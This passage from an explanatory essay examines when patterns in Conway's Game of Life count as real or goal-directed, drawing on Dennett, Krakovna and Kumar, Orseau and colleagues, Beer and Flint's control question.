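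Dennett thinks such a tendency can still be real. He illustrates this with a second set of bars, printed by a different method. His program scatters black dots thickly around five positions and more thinly elsewhere. It then picks a column of three neighbouring dots at random, turns all three to the majority colour, and repeats this many times. Bars with fairly sharp edges emerge, although the program contains no instruction to draw an edge.

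Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to predict people's behavior so much better that everyone would stop thinking that people have beliefs. Life is an awkward case for him because the complete lower-level theory already exists and makes no errors, yet enthusiasts still talk about gliders. Churchland could answer that, for a chess-playing pattern, the proper rival to "it wants to win" is the program's code, not the update rule. From the code, one could predict the player's blunders as well as its good moves. That seems right for someone with plenty of time, but an observer with one minute to guess the next move will still do better by asking what would win.

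For Donald Davidson, two good interpretations of the same person differ only as Fahrenheit and Celsius do. He would presumably say that the chess player is trying to win, and that observers may describe this in different but equivalent words. Dennett is less of a realist. He imagines that Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella and predict her equally well, but disagree about some important matters, even whether she will kill herself. Each treats his own failed predictions as noise. Dennett holds that there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. Two people studying the chess player might likewise disagree about when it will sacrifice its queen for an attack, yet predict its moves equally well overall.

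Dennett reads Richard Rorty as saying that the pattern exists only for the people who see it. On this view, people who describe each other in terms of beliefs seem to succeed because they have encouraged one another to think so, and chess lovers who look at the grid will find chess there for the same reason. Dennett replies that astrologers also have elaborate patterns and encourage one another, but people have got rich only by selling those patterns, never by betting on them. In Life, it is easy to check whether a pattern yields successful predictions, because the machine either sends out the predicted stream of gliders or it doesn't, whatever the observers have agreed.

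### Are real patterns too easy to find?

Some philosophers think that Dennett's test lets in far too much. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, points out that any data set is the sum of any pattern we choose and a remainder. Scientists often use this freedom. In measurements of sea height, oceanographers find a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation, hills and valleys on the scale of 150 metres from uneven gravity, and differences of 20 centimetres from tides, currents and the weather. McAllister sees no objective limit to how large the remainder can be before the pattern stops being real. He also argues that how well a pattern compresses the data depends on other causes that have nothing to do with the pattern. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

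If McAllister is right, the chess player is real, but so is every other pattern that anyone could read into the grid. Dennett's test, though, has one threshold that nobody needs to choose, which is that the pattern and its corrections together must be shorter than the full list. A portrait of Conway laid over a field of ash fails because including it makes the description longer. McAllister's point about other causes is correct, but Dennett can accept it because he defined a real pattern as a pattern in some particular data. McAllister wants to know which patterns reveal a separate cause in the world, and compression alone cannot settle that.

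James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter criterion in 2007. They wanted to stop real patterns from multiplying and to stop their reality from depending on how much error an observer will tolerate. In their version a real pattern must support predictions about cases that nobody has yet observed, and it must not be redundant. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, put this into symbols. K(D) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data D, and K(D|P) is the length of the shortest program that outputs D when it has P as an input. P is then a real pattern if, for some data D:

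- K(D|P) is smaller than K(D), so that P helps to describe D; and
- no Q with K(Q) smaller than K(P) is enough to produce the whole of D, which would make K(D|Q) zero.

Suñé and Martínez then show that patterns with irrelevant content can pass this test. Suppose the data are two copies of a 600-megabyte string, made by joining three random 200-megabyte strings. The first 200-megabyte string is a real pattern in the data because it occurs twice. But the same string with 200 megabytes of unrelated noise appended also passes, because it helps to describe the data just as much and nothing shorter than 600 megabytes could produce the whole. They therefore discard a pattern Q whenever some simpler P makes it useless, that is, whenever K(D|P,Q) equals K(D|P). Under this standard, "a glider heading south-east" can stay, but a version that adds an irrelevant detail, such as the day of the week, is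 discarded.

Ladyman and Ross measured patterns by logical depth, the number of steps the shortest program takes to produce them. Suñé and Martínez instead use the program's length, because most of the literature does. Logical depth seems better suited to Life, since describing it in terms of gliders and chess players mainly saves running time.

Even the repaired definition counts a random string P as real if someone writes it down twice and calls the result a dataset. Suñé and Martínez reply that the data must come from actual research. A Life grid can never fully meet that condition, because a designer can draw anything on it at the first step. But the designer cannot also choose what the grid will look like 1,000 steps later, because the rule determines it. The patterns in Life that deserve to be taken seriously are therefore those that help an observer predict later steps, as gliders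 and chess players both do.

Ladyman has long thought Life a misleading model. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, a chapter for the same 2026 volume as McAllister's, he still counts as real whatever is indispensable to reliable predictions and explanations. But he notes that Life has a bottom level known to be complete, and the sciences have no such level. Scientists also detect a real object in several independent ways, as when temperature affects many kinds of measurement, while a glider appears only in the states of cells. He also denies that gliders and eaters are genuine causes.

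Dennett answers Ladyman's last point by arguing that a predictive pattern makes a testable difference to what happens next. His example is a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch", which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. What readers understand by the sign predicts the crowd better than its colour or lettering does. One can test a glider in the same way, by deleting it before it reaches an eater and watching the eater stay undisturbed. Ladyman's other two points stand, and they are reasons for caution about applying conclusions from Life to the sciences.

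Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, is more sympathetic to the comparison. He says light is a travelling pattern in the electromagnetic field, just as a glider is a travelling pattern in the cells. He argues that anyone who calls higher-level things fictions must say the same of atoms, scientists and probably space itself, because physicists have not reached a bottom level. This argument does not work inside Life, where one could consistently hold that only the cells exist.

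Another of Wallace's arguments does carry over. He asks what the word "real" adds once everyone agrees on the facts, and he emphasizes the mathematical relation between levels, which is not a matter of taste. For the glider, this relation is a theorem about how the five-cell shape recurs on an empty grid, which even someone who denies that gliders exist must accept. Wallace adds, following Dennett, that alien scientists who could predict people atom by atom would be missing something if they did not know that a much simpler method also works. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay from AI safety research, argues that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, but that how well the intentional stance predicts the system for a given observer is objective.

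### Can a clever key find chess anywhere?

To see chess on the grid, an observer needs a key that pairs arrangements of cells with moves. Hilary Putnam and John Searle, writing around 1990, argued that such keys are too easy to make, and that with the right one almost any object "computes" almost anything. For example, a block never changes, but it would count as playing a famous recorded game under a key in which the block at step 1 stands for the first move, the block at step 2 for the second, and so on.

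In a footnote about his frames, Dennett discusses a similar trick, which is to name a frame "F" and send only the name. This doesn't compress the frame, because a system with a name for every possible frame needs names 900 bits long. The block's key has the same defect, because it contains the entire game. If each position offers about 30 legal moves, a game of 40 moves a side takes roughly 400 bits to record, and all of them are in the key. The chess machine's key contains only the code for moves, and it works for every game the machine plays.

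The difference shows up when someone tries to predict what happens next. The block's key covers only the recorded game, so it doesn't help with the next one. If an experimenter changes a few gliders to alter one side's move, the chess machine will produce a different reply, but the block will stay the same. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse turned this idea into a measure in 2021. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of his argument, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be.

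Short keys do not remove every disagreement. Dennett describes two people who agree exactly about what a device will do but take it for two different Turing machines. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are the errors. He thinks there is no fact about which machine it really is. This is a much smaller problem than reading chess into a block, since both interpretations still have to fit what the device does.

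### Does the player borrow its goal from its designer?

One can accept that the machine computes chess moves and still deny that it wants to win. Philosophers who hold this view distinguish original from derived intentionality, where intentionality means being about something or directed at it. The word "rain" has derived intentionality, since it is about rain only because people use it that way. The player's goal looks derived too, because a programmer wanted a machine that wins, wrote the program for that purpose and decided which streams of gliders would stand for which moves.

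Dennett replies that human goals have the same kind of history. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he imagines someone who wants to be alive in the 25th century and builds a robot to carry and protect a hibernation capsule until then. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and make plans that its owner never thought of, but all its goals come from the owner's wish to survive. Dennett argues that natural selection produced people in much the same way, as machines that preserve their genes, so if borrowed goals are not real, nobody has real goals. He gives a gentler version in *Pulling Our Own Strings*, a 2003 interview with Reason, where he says that values evolve and that people gradually take responsibility for the ones they started with.

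If stray gliders had happened to assemble the same arrangement of cells as the chess machine, it would play the same moves, which is a good reason to doubt that a goal's origin decides whether it is real. But the machine's designer also supplied the key for reading its gliders as chess moves. Nothing happens to the machine when it loses. Checkmate is one more stream of gliders, which matters only to somebody who has the key, and with another key of the same structure one could read the games as battles between two armies. An animal's goal of staying alive needs no key, because an animal that fails at it dies. So although an observer can clearly predict the chess player by its goal, it is a weak example of a pattern with a goal of its own. A pattern that had to protect itself from other patterns moving across the grid would be a better example.

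### Avoiding harm when the future is fixed

Dennett took up that kind of pattern in *Freedom Evolves* (2003), his book on free will. He uses Peter van Inwagen's definition of determinism, on which there is at any instant exactly one physically possible future. Life fits this definition, but a state of the grid can have more than one possible past. A block, for example, could have been a block one step earlier, or any of four L-shaped groups of three cells. Alfino's *MAR 10*, a page of notes for a university course, lists three claims from Dennett's chapter on the subject: determinism does not make events inevitable, indeterminism would not give anyone free will, and a deterministic world contains real options.

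The claim about inevitability depends on what the word means. Dennett takes "inevitable" to mean "unavoidable", and he points out that deterministic worlds can contain things that are good at avoiding. In the interview he gives the example of a baseball that was going to hit somebody's head until the person saw it and ducked. On a Life grid, a glider heading for a machine will damage it unless the machine has some part that detects the glider and, say, fires another to destroy it. Machines with and without that part run on the same 18 entries and have equally fixed futures, but only those with it survive. Designers already build in simpler protection, such as the 0E0P metacell's ability to absorb unwanted building instructions.

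Dennett also borrows a distinction from Gary Drescher, a theorist of artificial intelligence. A situation-action machine has a list of conditions with a response for each. A choice machine predicts the outcomes of different actions and picks the action whose outcome it values most. Life's update rule has the form of a situation-action list with 18 entries. A chess program that looks ahead before it moves is a choice machine, and the update rule can run one. A pattern can therefore compare outcomes even though no entry in the rule does.

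A critic will object that the machine destroys the incoming glider every time one restarts the same grid, so it could not have done otherwise and the glider was never going to hit it. Dennett responds by looking at similar grids instead of the identical one, because he takes claims about what would have happened to be about a set of worlds that resemble the actual one. A good avoider still stops a glider that starts a few cells to one side or ten steps later, but the machine breaks if somebody removes its detector. These claims hold even though each of those grids has only one future.

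This does not mean that the machine could have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances. Philosophers who think freedom requires that ability will say that Dennett has explained avoidance but not freedom. Their objection does not count against the avoidance itself. Meacham (2014) observes in *Freedom and the Game of Life* that the practical effects Dennett describes are real whether or not the universe is deterministic.

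## When does a pattern in Life count as pursuing a goal?

A machine that detects an incoming glider and destroys it seems to be protecting something, while a block simply stays unchanged. Under Dennett's intentional stance, observers decide whether describing either one in terms of goals helps them predict it. Researchers in artificial life and AI safety have looked for stricter definitions that anyone could check by examining the cells. These definitions classify even the glider differently, partly because some are based on whether a pattern holds together and others on whether it brings about an outcome.

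### Optimizing systems

*The Ground of Optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier measure of optimization, based on how unlikely an outcome is and how highly an agent ranks it, presupposes an agent. Flint's definition applies to whole systems, such as builders together with their bricks, and does not require any part to be in charge.

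Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)². With Flint's step size, each round replaces x with x − 0.004x(x² − 2), so a guess of 1 becomes 1.004. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 mid-run, the next round gives 2.916, and the program still ends at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Flint's basin is too large, because it includes every number the computer can store. A small negative guess leads to minus the square root of two, and with a guess above about 22.4, each round overshoots further than the last.

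A ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system stronger, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. A capped bottle of water is not one either, because the cap keeps the water in but nothing brings back water that is already outside. A tree is an optimizing system, because it can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down.

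Flint grades these systems in three ways. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how far the part that optimizes can be separated from the part it works on, which is easy for a robot moving a vase and impossible for a tree. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change would give the system a different target. Altering a few memory registers could make the robot move the vase to another spot, but no such change would make the ball roll somewhere else.

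### Definitions for the grid

Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, define two of these measures, robustness and retargetability, for Life. They chose Life because an agent there is made of the same cells as its surroundings, and the rule marks no boundary between them. Because the grid is deterministic, asking what a pattern would do elsewhere makes sense only if there is a way to put the same pattern into different surroundings, so their definitions start with that operation.

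- A **pattern** is a state of the whole grid, a function that makes each cell on or off. The candidate agent, p, is a pattern with finitely many live cells.
- A **context**, c, is another pattern, which supplies the surroundings.
- A **mask**, m, marks the cells that p takes over. By default these are p's live cells and every cell that touches one.
- The **instantiation** of p in c, written c(p), is the grid that matches p wherever the mask is true and matches c everywhere else.
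- A **property**, P, is a set of grids. A run achieves P if the grid belongs to P at some step, and fixes P if the grid belongs to P at every step from some point on.
- **Robustness:** p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the run that starts from c(p) achieves P.
- **Basin of attraction:** for a given p and P, this is the largest set of contexts within which p is robust for P.
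- **Retargetability:** p is retargetable for a set of properties if there is a single set of contexts C such that, for each property P in the set, some small change to p produces a pattern that is robust for P within C.

Let p be an eater, and let P contain only the grid with the eater and nothing else. Let C contain every grid whose only live cells are a glider somewhere on the path that leads into the eater. In each case the run ends with the eater alone on the grid, so the eater is robust for P within C. A pattern looks more like an optimizer as C gets larger and P gets smaller.

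Disturbances enter these runs through the context, so a glider that will hit the pattern after 500 steps is already on the grid at the start. Direct damage to the pattern falls outside the definition. A block that loses one of its four cells recovers in one step, while a block with a fifth live cell against one edge disappears in four. Removing or adding a cell in these ways doesn't count as a change of context, because the mask fixes both the block's cells and the ring around them.

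The table applies the definitions to five patterns. Krakovna and Kumar give the targets and changes for the gun and the Turing machine. They do not discuss the last column for the block, glider and eater, but its entries follow from their definitions.

| Pattern | Target | Contexts in which it reaches the target | What stops it | Small change that gives a new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | the grid holds this block and nothing else | grids with only distant debris that dies out by itself | a glider that hits it | moving it |
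| Glider | a glider is in the south-east quarter of the grid | grids of still lifes that are clear of its path | almost anything in its path | rotating it |
| Eater | the grid holds this eater and nothing else | grids with well-spaced gliders on the right path | gliders on most other paths | sliding it along the gliders' path |
| Glider gun | a glider is in a chosen quarter of the grid | grids of still lifes that are clear of the gun and its four possible lines of fire | anything that damages the gun | rotating it |
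| Turing machine that doubles strings | the tape holds the doubled string | grids of still lifes that are clear of the machine | almost anything that touches it | putting a different string on the tape |

Krakovna and Kumar judge that the eater is an optimizing system, like the ball in the valley, and that the block and the glider are not. They compare the block to the bottle cap and the glider to the satellite. They also imagine a "mobile eater", which nobody has built, that would roam the grid looking for patterns to consume, and they compare it to the valley with the robot.

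Retargetability is easy to achieve under these definitions. The gun qualifies because rotating it sends its gliders into a different quarter of the grid, but a single glider qualifies for the same reason. Rotation switches many cells, so it is a small change only when measured by the length of its description. Changing the Turing machine's input is a better example because the change is small by any measure and every string gives a different target.

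### The problem of size

Whether a pattern counts as pursuing a goal depends largely on the sizes of its sets of contexts and targets, and Krakovna and Kumar say they have not found the right way to measure these. Counting members does not work on an infinite grid. Infinitely many grids have one glider on the eater's path, and one can pair them exactly with the grids that hold any finite pattern, so the two sets are the same size. The other candidates they list include the number of live cells, the area the cells cover, and Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a pattern. Suñé and Martínez apply this last measure to real patterns.

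An early version of their post listed the empty board as an optimizing system, because one or two live cells added to it die and the board becomes empty again. They withdrew the example after noticing that the same reasoning makes every finite pattern an optimizing system. For instance, two live cells placed far from a block die, leaving only the block, and the same is true of a glider, a gun or a heap of ash.

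One reader replied that the result was acceptable, and compared it to two planets colliding 20 light years from Earth. Humanity and the planets form a single system in which the collision reliably happens, but it is more sensible to treat them as two systems that do not affect each other. This suggests counting only contexts that eventually change what happens to the pattern's own cells. The distant pair of live cells then no longer counts, but the eater's gliders still do. No context in the table counts for the gun or the Turing machine, which were robust in those examples because the still lifes around them never disturbed them.

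Another reader proposed a measure from statistical physics, the logarithm of the number of states in a set. Suppose a stream of 200 slots, each holding a glider or a gap, is heading for an eater. There are 2^200 such streams, or 200 bits, and the eater turns all of them into the same final grid, which is 0 bits. That reduction seems to overrate a seven-cell pattern. The eater does the same thing to every glider, so the number of streams is a poor measure of how much it can cope with.

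### Can a pattern be both robust and retargetable?

Krakovna and Kumar suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict, because if a small change to a pattern gives it a new target, some contexts will make that change. For example, if a glider alters one symbol on the Turing machine's tape, the machine still works but computes the answer to a different question. If the set of contexts includes that glider, the machine is not robust for its original target.

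The argument is sound for a machine with an exposed tape, but it doesn't show that the two properties must conflict. A change can be small and still be hard for the surroundings to cause. Anyone can change a thermostat's target by turning its dial, but a locked cover prevents this without making the thermostat worse at controlling the temperature. A machine in Life could in principle keep its tape behind eaters and accept new input only in a long code that stray gliders would almost never produce. How well that could work depends on what else is on the grid.

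### How the chess player scores

The chess machine in Dennett's example plays against itself. Suppose instead that its opponent's moves arrive as streams of gliders from elsewhere on the grid, and that its target is any grid in which it has just sent out the stream that encodes a checkmating move. An opponent with 30 legal moves on each of 40 turns can play in 30^40 (about 10^59) ways. A strong program would win against nearly all of these, since most are more or less random play.

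30^40 possibilities correspond to about 196 bits, slightly less than the eater's 200. But the chess player has to reply differently to different moves, and a player using a fixed list of replies would soon lose. The working definition of a goal-directed pattern requires such varied responses, but Krakovna and Kumar's definition of robustness does not.

The chess player is also highly retargetable. Reversing the sign of the program's rating of positions would produce a player that tries to lose. The chess player scores high on Flint's measure of duality because the program is separate from the stored position it works on. But it is robust only to gliders that arrive through one input channel in the right code. A single glider that hits the machine anywhere else could wreck it, and it can't repair itself, whereas an eater recovers from the collisions it is suited to.

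### Agents and devices

A different approach keeps Dennett's idea of comparing predictions and makes it a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, assume that someone has already separated a system from its surroundings and recorded its inputs and outputs. A device description gives the output for each situation directly. An agent description gives a goal, and predicts that the system will usually choose the best action for reaching it. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

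P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all the agent descriptions, and D is the same average for the devices.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a small maze with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices choose each move based on the triangle's last move and what is in front of it. Each agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. The odds below follow from the probabilities reported in the paper.

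| Behaviour of the triangle | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| goes straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| takes 66 steps to reach a balloon that is 36 steps away | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| moves at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route gives stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, mainly because it is longer and harder to explain as a set of reflexes. In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. The calculation strongly favours an agent if agents can change goals partway, and a device if they cannot. It also favours a device for a triangle that follows the walls, but "avoid walls" was not among the four goals, so the calculation left out the most natural description of that triangle as an agent.

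Orseau and colleagues also compare goal-based and mechanical descriptions of a falling stone, a thermostat and the Go program AlphaGo. "It wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the stone follows a parabola, so a physical law is a better description. The thermostat is borderline, because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo contains a network that picks strong moves without searching ahead. "It wants to win at Go" is far shorter than the network's mechanical description, which is a huge list of numbers.

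A glider is like the stone. "One cell diagonally every four steps" fully describes its path, so saying that it wants to go south-east adds nothing. An eater seems closer to the thermostat. The chess player is like the Go network, at least for observers who know how to decode its moves.

This conclusion about the chess player depends on counting computing time. If only length matters, a device description never needs to be much longer than an agent description, because the device can be a general-purpose planner with the goal written in, which adds at most the length of the planner. In Life, the starting grid and the update rule already give a short device description, though a very slow one to run. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that penalizes slow programs. They warn that almost everything may then look like an agent, because their method doesn't penalize the time an agent spends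 planning, and they propose a penalty on goals to compensate.

### A goal for every pattern

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that no test of this kind can work by checking only whether some goal fits. They describe a system purely by its behaviour, meaning the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs. An observer then attributes to the system an imagined "teleo-environment" with a success signal that the system cannot see. This environment represents both what the system believes about its surroundings and what it wants. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once.

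Every system has a permissible attribution, since one can imagine an environment in which it succeeds whatever it does. All deterministic systems, and no others, also have an attribution under which their behaviour is the only optimal one. Choosing at random between two behaviours cannot be the only optimum, because following either one consistently would do at least as well.

For a deterministic system, one can build the required environment directly. The environment presents every possible input with nonzero probability and tosses a coin at each step. A system placed in it succeeds when the coin lands heads, provided it has always behaved exactly as the original system would. Once it departs from that behavior, it can no longer succeed. A system that never departs eventually succeeds with probability 1, while one that departs after ten steps has a 1 in 1,024 chance of never succeeding.

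Life is deterministic, so once an observer fixes any pattern's inputs and outputs, the pattern is the unique best way to achieve some goal. For example, a block counts as perfectly rational if the observer assigns it the belief that it must remain a block or lose everything. *Defining optimization* describes the same difficulty for optimizers, since an observer can always claim that a system was aiming for exactly the outcome it reached.

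McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, give the proofs and question whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents in this way even in principle. Their theorem rules out a yes-or-no test based on whether a suitable goal exists. It is a much weaker objection to Orseau and colleagues' comparison, which can give a low prior probability to a goal that merely lists everything the system does. McGregor and colleagues accept that such goals are rarely useful explanations and that their framework cannot yet rank one attribution above another. They suspect that the solution is bounded rationality, which compares a system only with others that share its limits. For an eater, that might mean asking whether any other seven-cell pattern would keep the path clear as well as the eater does.

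On their account, the attributed beliefs should also change over time in a slightly odd way. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at its first step but cannot tell whether it did. To succeed at the second step, it must press A if the first succeeded and B if the first failed. Since it only needs to succeed once, the second press matters only if the first step failed, so it should press B, as if it were sure it had failed. An observer who attributes ordinary beliefs to it would expect it to press A.

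In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) examine a system's internal states instead. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent must act without seeing the full state of its surroundings. Biehl and Virgo check whether each internal state can stand for a set of beliefs, whether those beliefs change correctly with each new observation, and whether the system acts optimally given them. This would distinguish a chess program that tracks the position from one that happened to produce the same moves without tracking it. But McGregor and colleagues note that earlier work of this kind found the conditions on beliefs fairly weak, so simple systems may also pass.

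### Where does a pattern end?

All of these tests need someone to specify which cells belong to the system. Krakovna and Kumar's mask specifies them only at the first step, and their definitions include no way to track the agent after that. This is a serious gap for a glider, which moves off the masked cells within a few steps.

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, has studied the glider's boundary for two decades, starting with *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* in 2004. He uses the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They defined a living thing as a network of processes that produces the components that keep the network going. The standard example is a cell, whose chemistry maintains the membrane that holds the chemistry in.

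In a glider, the processes are applications of the update rule. Each turns a cell on, turns it off or leaves it unchanged, and the results determine the next states of nearby cells. Beer (2014) points out in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* that the five live cells can only continue the glider's cycle if all the other cells touching them are off. He therefore includes those 17 cells in the glider as its boundary. This gives a glider 22 cells, the same ones that Krakovna and Kumar's default mask covers.

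Another 24 cells surround these 22. Each can be on or off, which gives 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible surroundings. Beer tried them all on each of the glider's two basic shapes, which he calls the wedge and the rocket. The wedge leads to a glider at the next step in 72,440 cases and the rocket in 22,496. Because 1,148 surroundings work for both shapes, 93,788 work for at least one, or about 0.6 per cent of all those possible.

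The surroundings a glider can survive fall into six classes according to what they do to it. Some leave its course unchanged, some turn it 90 degrees and some reverse it. Beer describes these classes as the only distinctions a glider can make about the world. He describes the surroundings it survives as good for it and those that destroy it as bad for it.

Beer also placed the wedge in each of the 16.8 million surroundings on an otherwise empty grid and ran the rule. Of the 72,440 gliders that survived the first step, only 4,458 survived the second and 2,241 lasted beyond the tenth.

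The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo has objected that self-production distinguishes only between existing and not existing. He argues that an agent must also be able to do better or worse, and to steer away from danger before it is too late. Beer replies that a glider's reactions change what it can survive next, so they already amount to different valuations of its situation. Di Paolo seems to have the better case, because only about 3 per cent of the wedges that survive the first step last beyond the tenth, and nothing in the results suggests that the glider's turns tend to take it out of danger.

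Beer's own later work supports this. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) worked out the glider's full network of 352 processes and 5,912 links, and derived from it the conditions under which a glider continues to exist. Some of those conditions involve cells two layers out, which cannot affect the glider until the following step, so the glider cannot detect how close it is to destruction.

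Beer and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends partly on a choice by the observer. They count a glider as destroyed if anything interrupts its organization, even if a glider reappears immediately. By the same standard, the kickback collision that designers use in circuits destroys two gliders and makes a new one, rather than turning a glider around. An eater would also count as destroyed and replaced each time it absorbed a glider, because absorbing one briefly disrupts its shape. Yet Krakovna and Kumar count the eater as an optimizer solely because it can recover from such disruptions.

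Self-production also covers more than gliders. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Beer's finding that blocks and blinkers meet both of Maturana and Varela's conditions, and adopts the working hypothesis that all still lifes, oscillators and spaceships do. If so, almost everything in a field of ash is self-producing. The criterion helps identify what counts as one thing on the grid, but meeting it brings a block no closer to having a goal.

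### Boundaries from statistics

Beer begins with a pattern that enthusiasts had already named. Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, wanted a method that needs no prior idea of which patterns are interesting. He treats a possible agent as a pattern across space and time, that is, a list of facts such as "this cell is on at step 7". The list may follow a glider from cell to cell as it moves. Biehl then measures whether the facts belong together:

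ι(x) = the minimum, over all ways of splitting x into groups, of log [ p(x) / (p(x₁) × p(x₂) × …) ]

Here p(x) is the probability that all the facts hold, and p(x₁), p(x₂) and so on are the probabilities of the separate groups. Suppose two cells are each on half the time. If they are independent, both are on with probability 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so ι is zero and the pair is not a unit. If they always match, both are on with probability 1/2, which is twice the product, so ι is 1 bit. Biehl counts a pattern as an entity when ι is above zero, which means that the pattern can't be divided into independent parts.

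On a grid with a random start, a glider's path should pass this test, because its cells at one step determine its cells at the next. Older methods for filtering cellular automata can also highlight gliders, but Biehl notes that they often leave everything highlighted joined together, with no rule for dividing it into separate things. One drawback of his own measure is the number of ways to split a pattern. Ten facts can be split in more than 115,000 ways, and a glider's 22 cells over a four-step cycle involve many more than ten facts. Another is that much short-lived debris would also pass, since any cell's state depends on its neighbours' previous states. A follow-up, *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017), considers what acting and perceiving could mean for such entities, a necessary next step for an account of agents.

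In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, approached the problem by imagining observers who know nothing about Life's rule. The observers have two sensors, A and B, on cells 25 places apart along a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1 per cent of steps. If the sensors fired independently, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 per cent of steps, but it does so 100 times as often. The observers guess that something travels from A to B, and call it a glider without knowing what it looks like.

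The observers then train a model to predict the readings, and look inside it for why the readings are correlated. In the simplest case, the model contains a simulated grid, and the explanation is that five cells sometimes form a certain shape near A and nothing gets in its way. To find out whether a new pair of readings came from a glider, the observers check whether those two things happened in the model. This defines a glider as whatever accounts for the correlation, so the observers don't have to specify its outline in advance.

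The explanation includes how the gliders arose, which causes a problem. If the observers have only seen gliders that formed by chance, the method may treat a glider from a gun as an anomaly, although it has the same five cells. The researchers suggested looking for the latest common cause of both readings, which would leave out the glider's origin, but they were not sure this would work. The method was meant to help people locate things they care about inside an AI system's model of the world, and it does not determine whether those things have goals.

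### Comparing the verdicts

The table compares the main criteria. Krakovna and Kumar judged the first three patterns themselves, and Beer's analysis covers the block and the glider. The remaining entries come from applying each criterion as described above.

| Criterion | Block | Glider | Eater | Chess player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizing system (Krakovna and Kumar) | no | no | yes | yes, against an opponent's moves |
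| Self-producing unit (Beer) | yes | yes | yes at rest, but not through a collision | not worked out |
| Agent more probable than device (Orseau and colleagues) | no | no | borderline | yes |
| Uniquely optimal for some goal (McGregor and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The chess player does best on the criteria that are most selective about goals. The block passes only the criteria that require a pattern to stay intact or to behave in a way that fits at least one goal. The eater is hard to classify because it reliably produces one outcome but has only one way of producing it.

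The conflict over the glider is smaller than it looks in the table. Beer's 24 surrounding cells lie just outside Krakovna and Kumar's mask, so in their terms he calculated part of a basin of attraction, with "there is still a glider" as the target. For the wedge and a period of just over ten steps, that part contains 2,241 of the 16.8 million possible surroundings, or about one in 7,500. Whether this is enough to count as robust depends on how large the basin must be, which Krakovna and Kumar left open. Nobody seems to have published the same count for an eater, though the method would work there too and would show how much more robust an eater is than a glider.

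## Could an agent in Life survive and control its surroundings?

Beer's count for the glider covers only the 24 cells just outside its boundary. An agent with a large goal would have to deal with the rest of the grid too. In 2021 Flint turned this into a definite problem, which he calls the control question.

In one thought experiment, a grid is 10^30 cells on a side. A designer chooses the starting state of a square in the top-left corner, 10^20 cells on a side, without seeing the other cells, which are on or off at random. The designer wants the whole grid to look as much as possible like a giant smiley face after 10^60 steps. Can any starting state for the corner achieve this?

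The corner covers only one part in 10^20 of the grid. A glider could cross the grid diagonally in 4 × 10^30 steps, which leaves plenty of time for travel. But the grid has 10^60 cells, so a single machine handling them one at a time would have only one step for each. Many machines would have to work at once, most of them far from the corner. Large machines in Life usually move by rebuilding themselves somewhere else.

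Flint asks only for a resemblance because exact control is impossible. Some states of the grid, called Gardens of Eden, cannot arise from any earlier state. For any given filling of the other cells, each starting state of the corner also leads to exactly one outcome, so at most 2^(10^40) of the grid's 2^(10^60) possible states can be reached, and nearly all are out of reach. The target therefore has to be simple, and an approximate match has to count as success.

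Richard Kennaway, one of Flint's readers, found a short proof that no pattern in the corner can succeed with every filling of the rest of the grid. Suppose the rest of the grid is empty except for the opposite corner, which contains a copy of the designer's pattern turned through 180 degrees. The starting grid looks the same upside down. Since the update rule treats all directions alike, every later grid has the same symmetry, so the grid can never form a smiley face, which lacks it. Other fillings might contain an agent that is trying to draw a frown. Flint therefore changed the question to require success with at least 99 per cent of fillings, although he writes in an appendix that he would accept 1 per cent.

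### Would the solution have to be intelligent?

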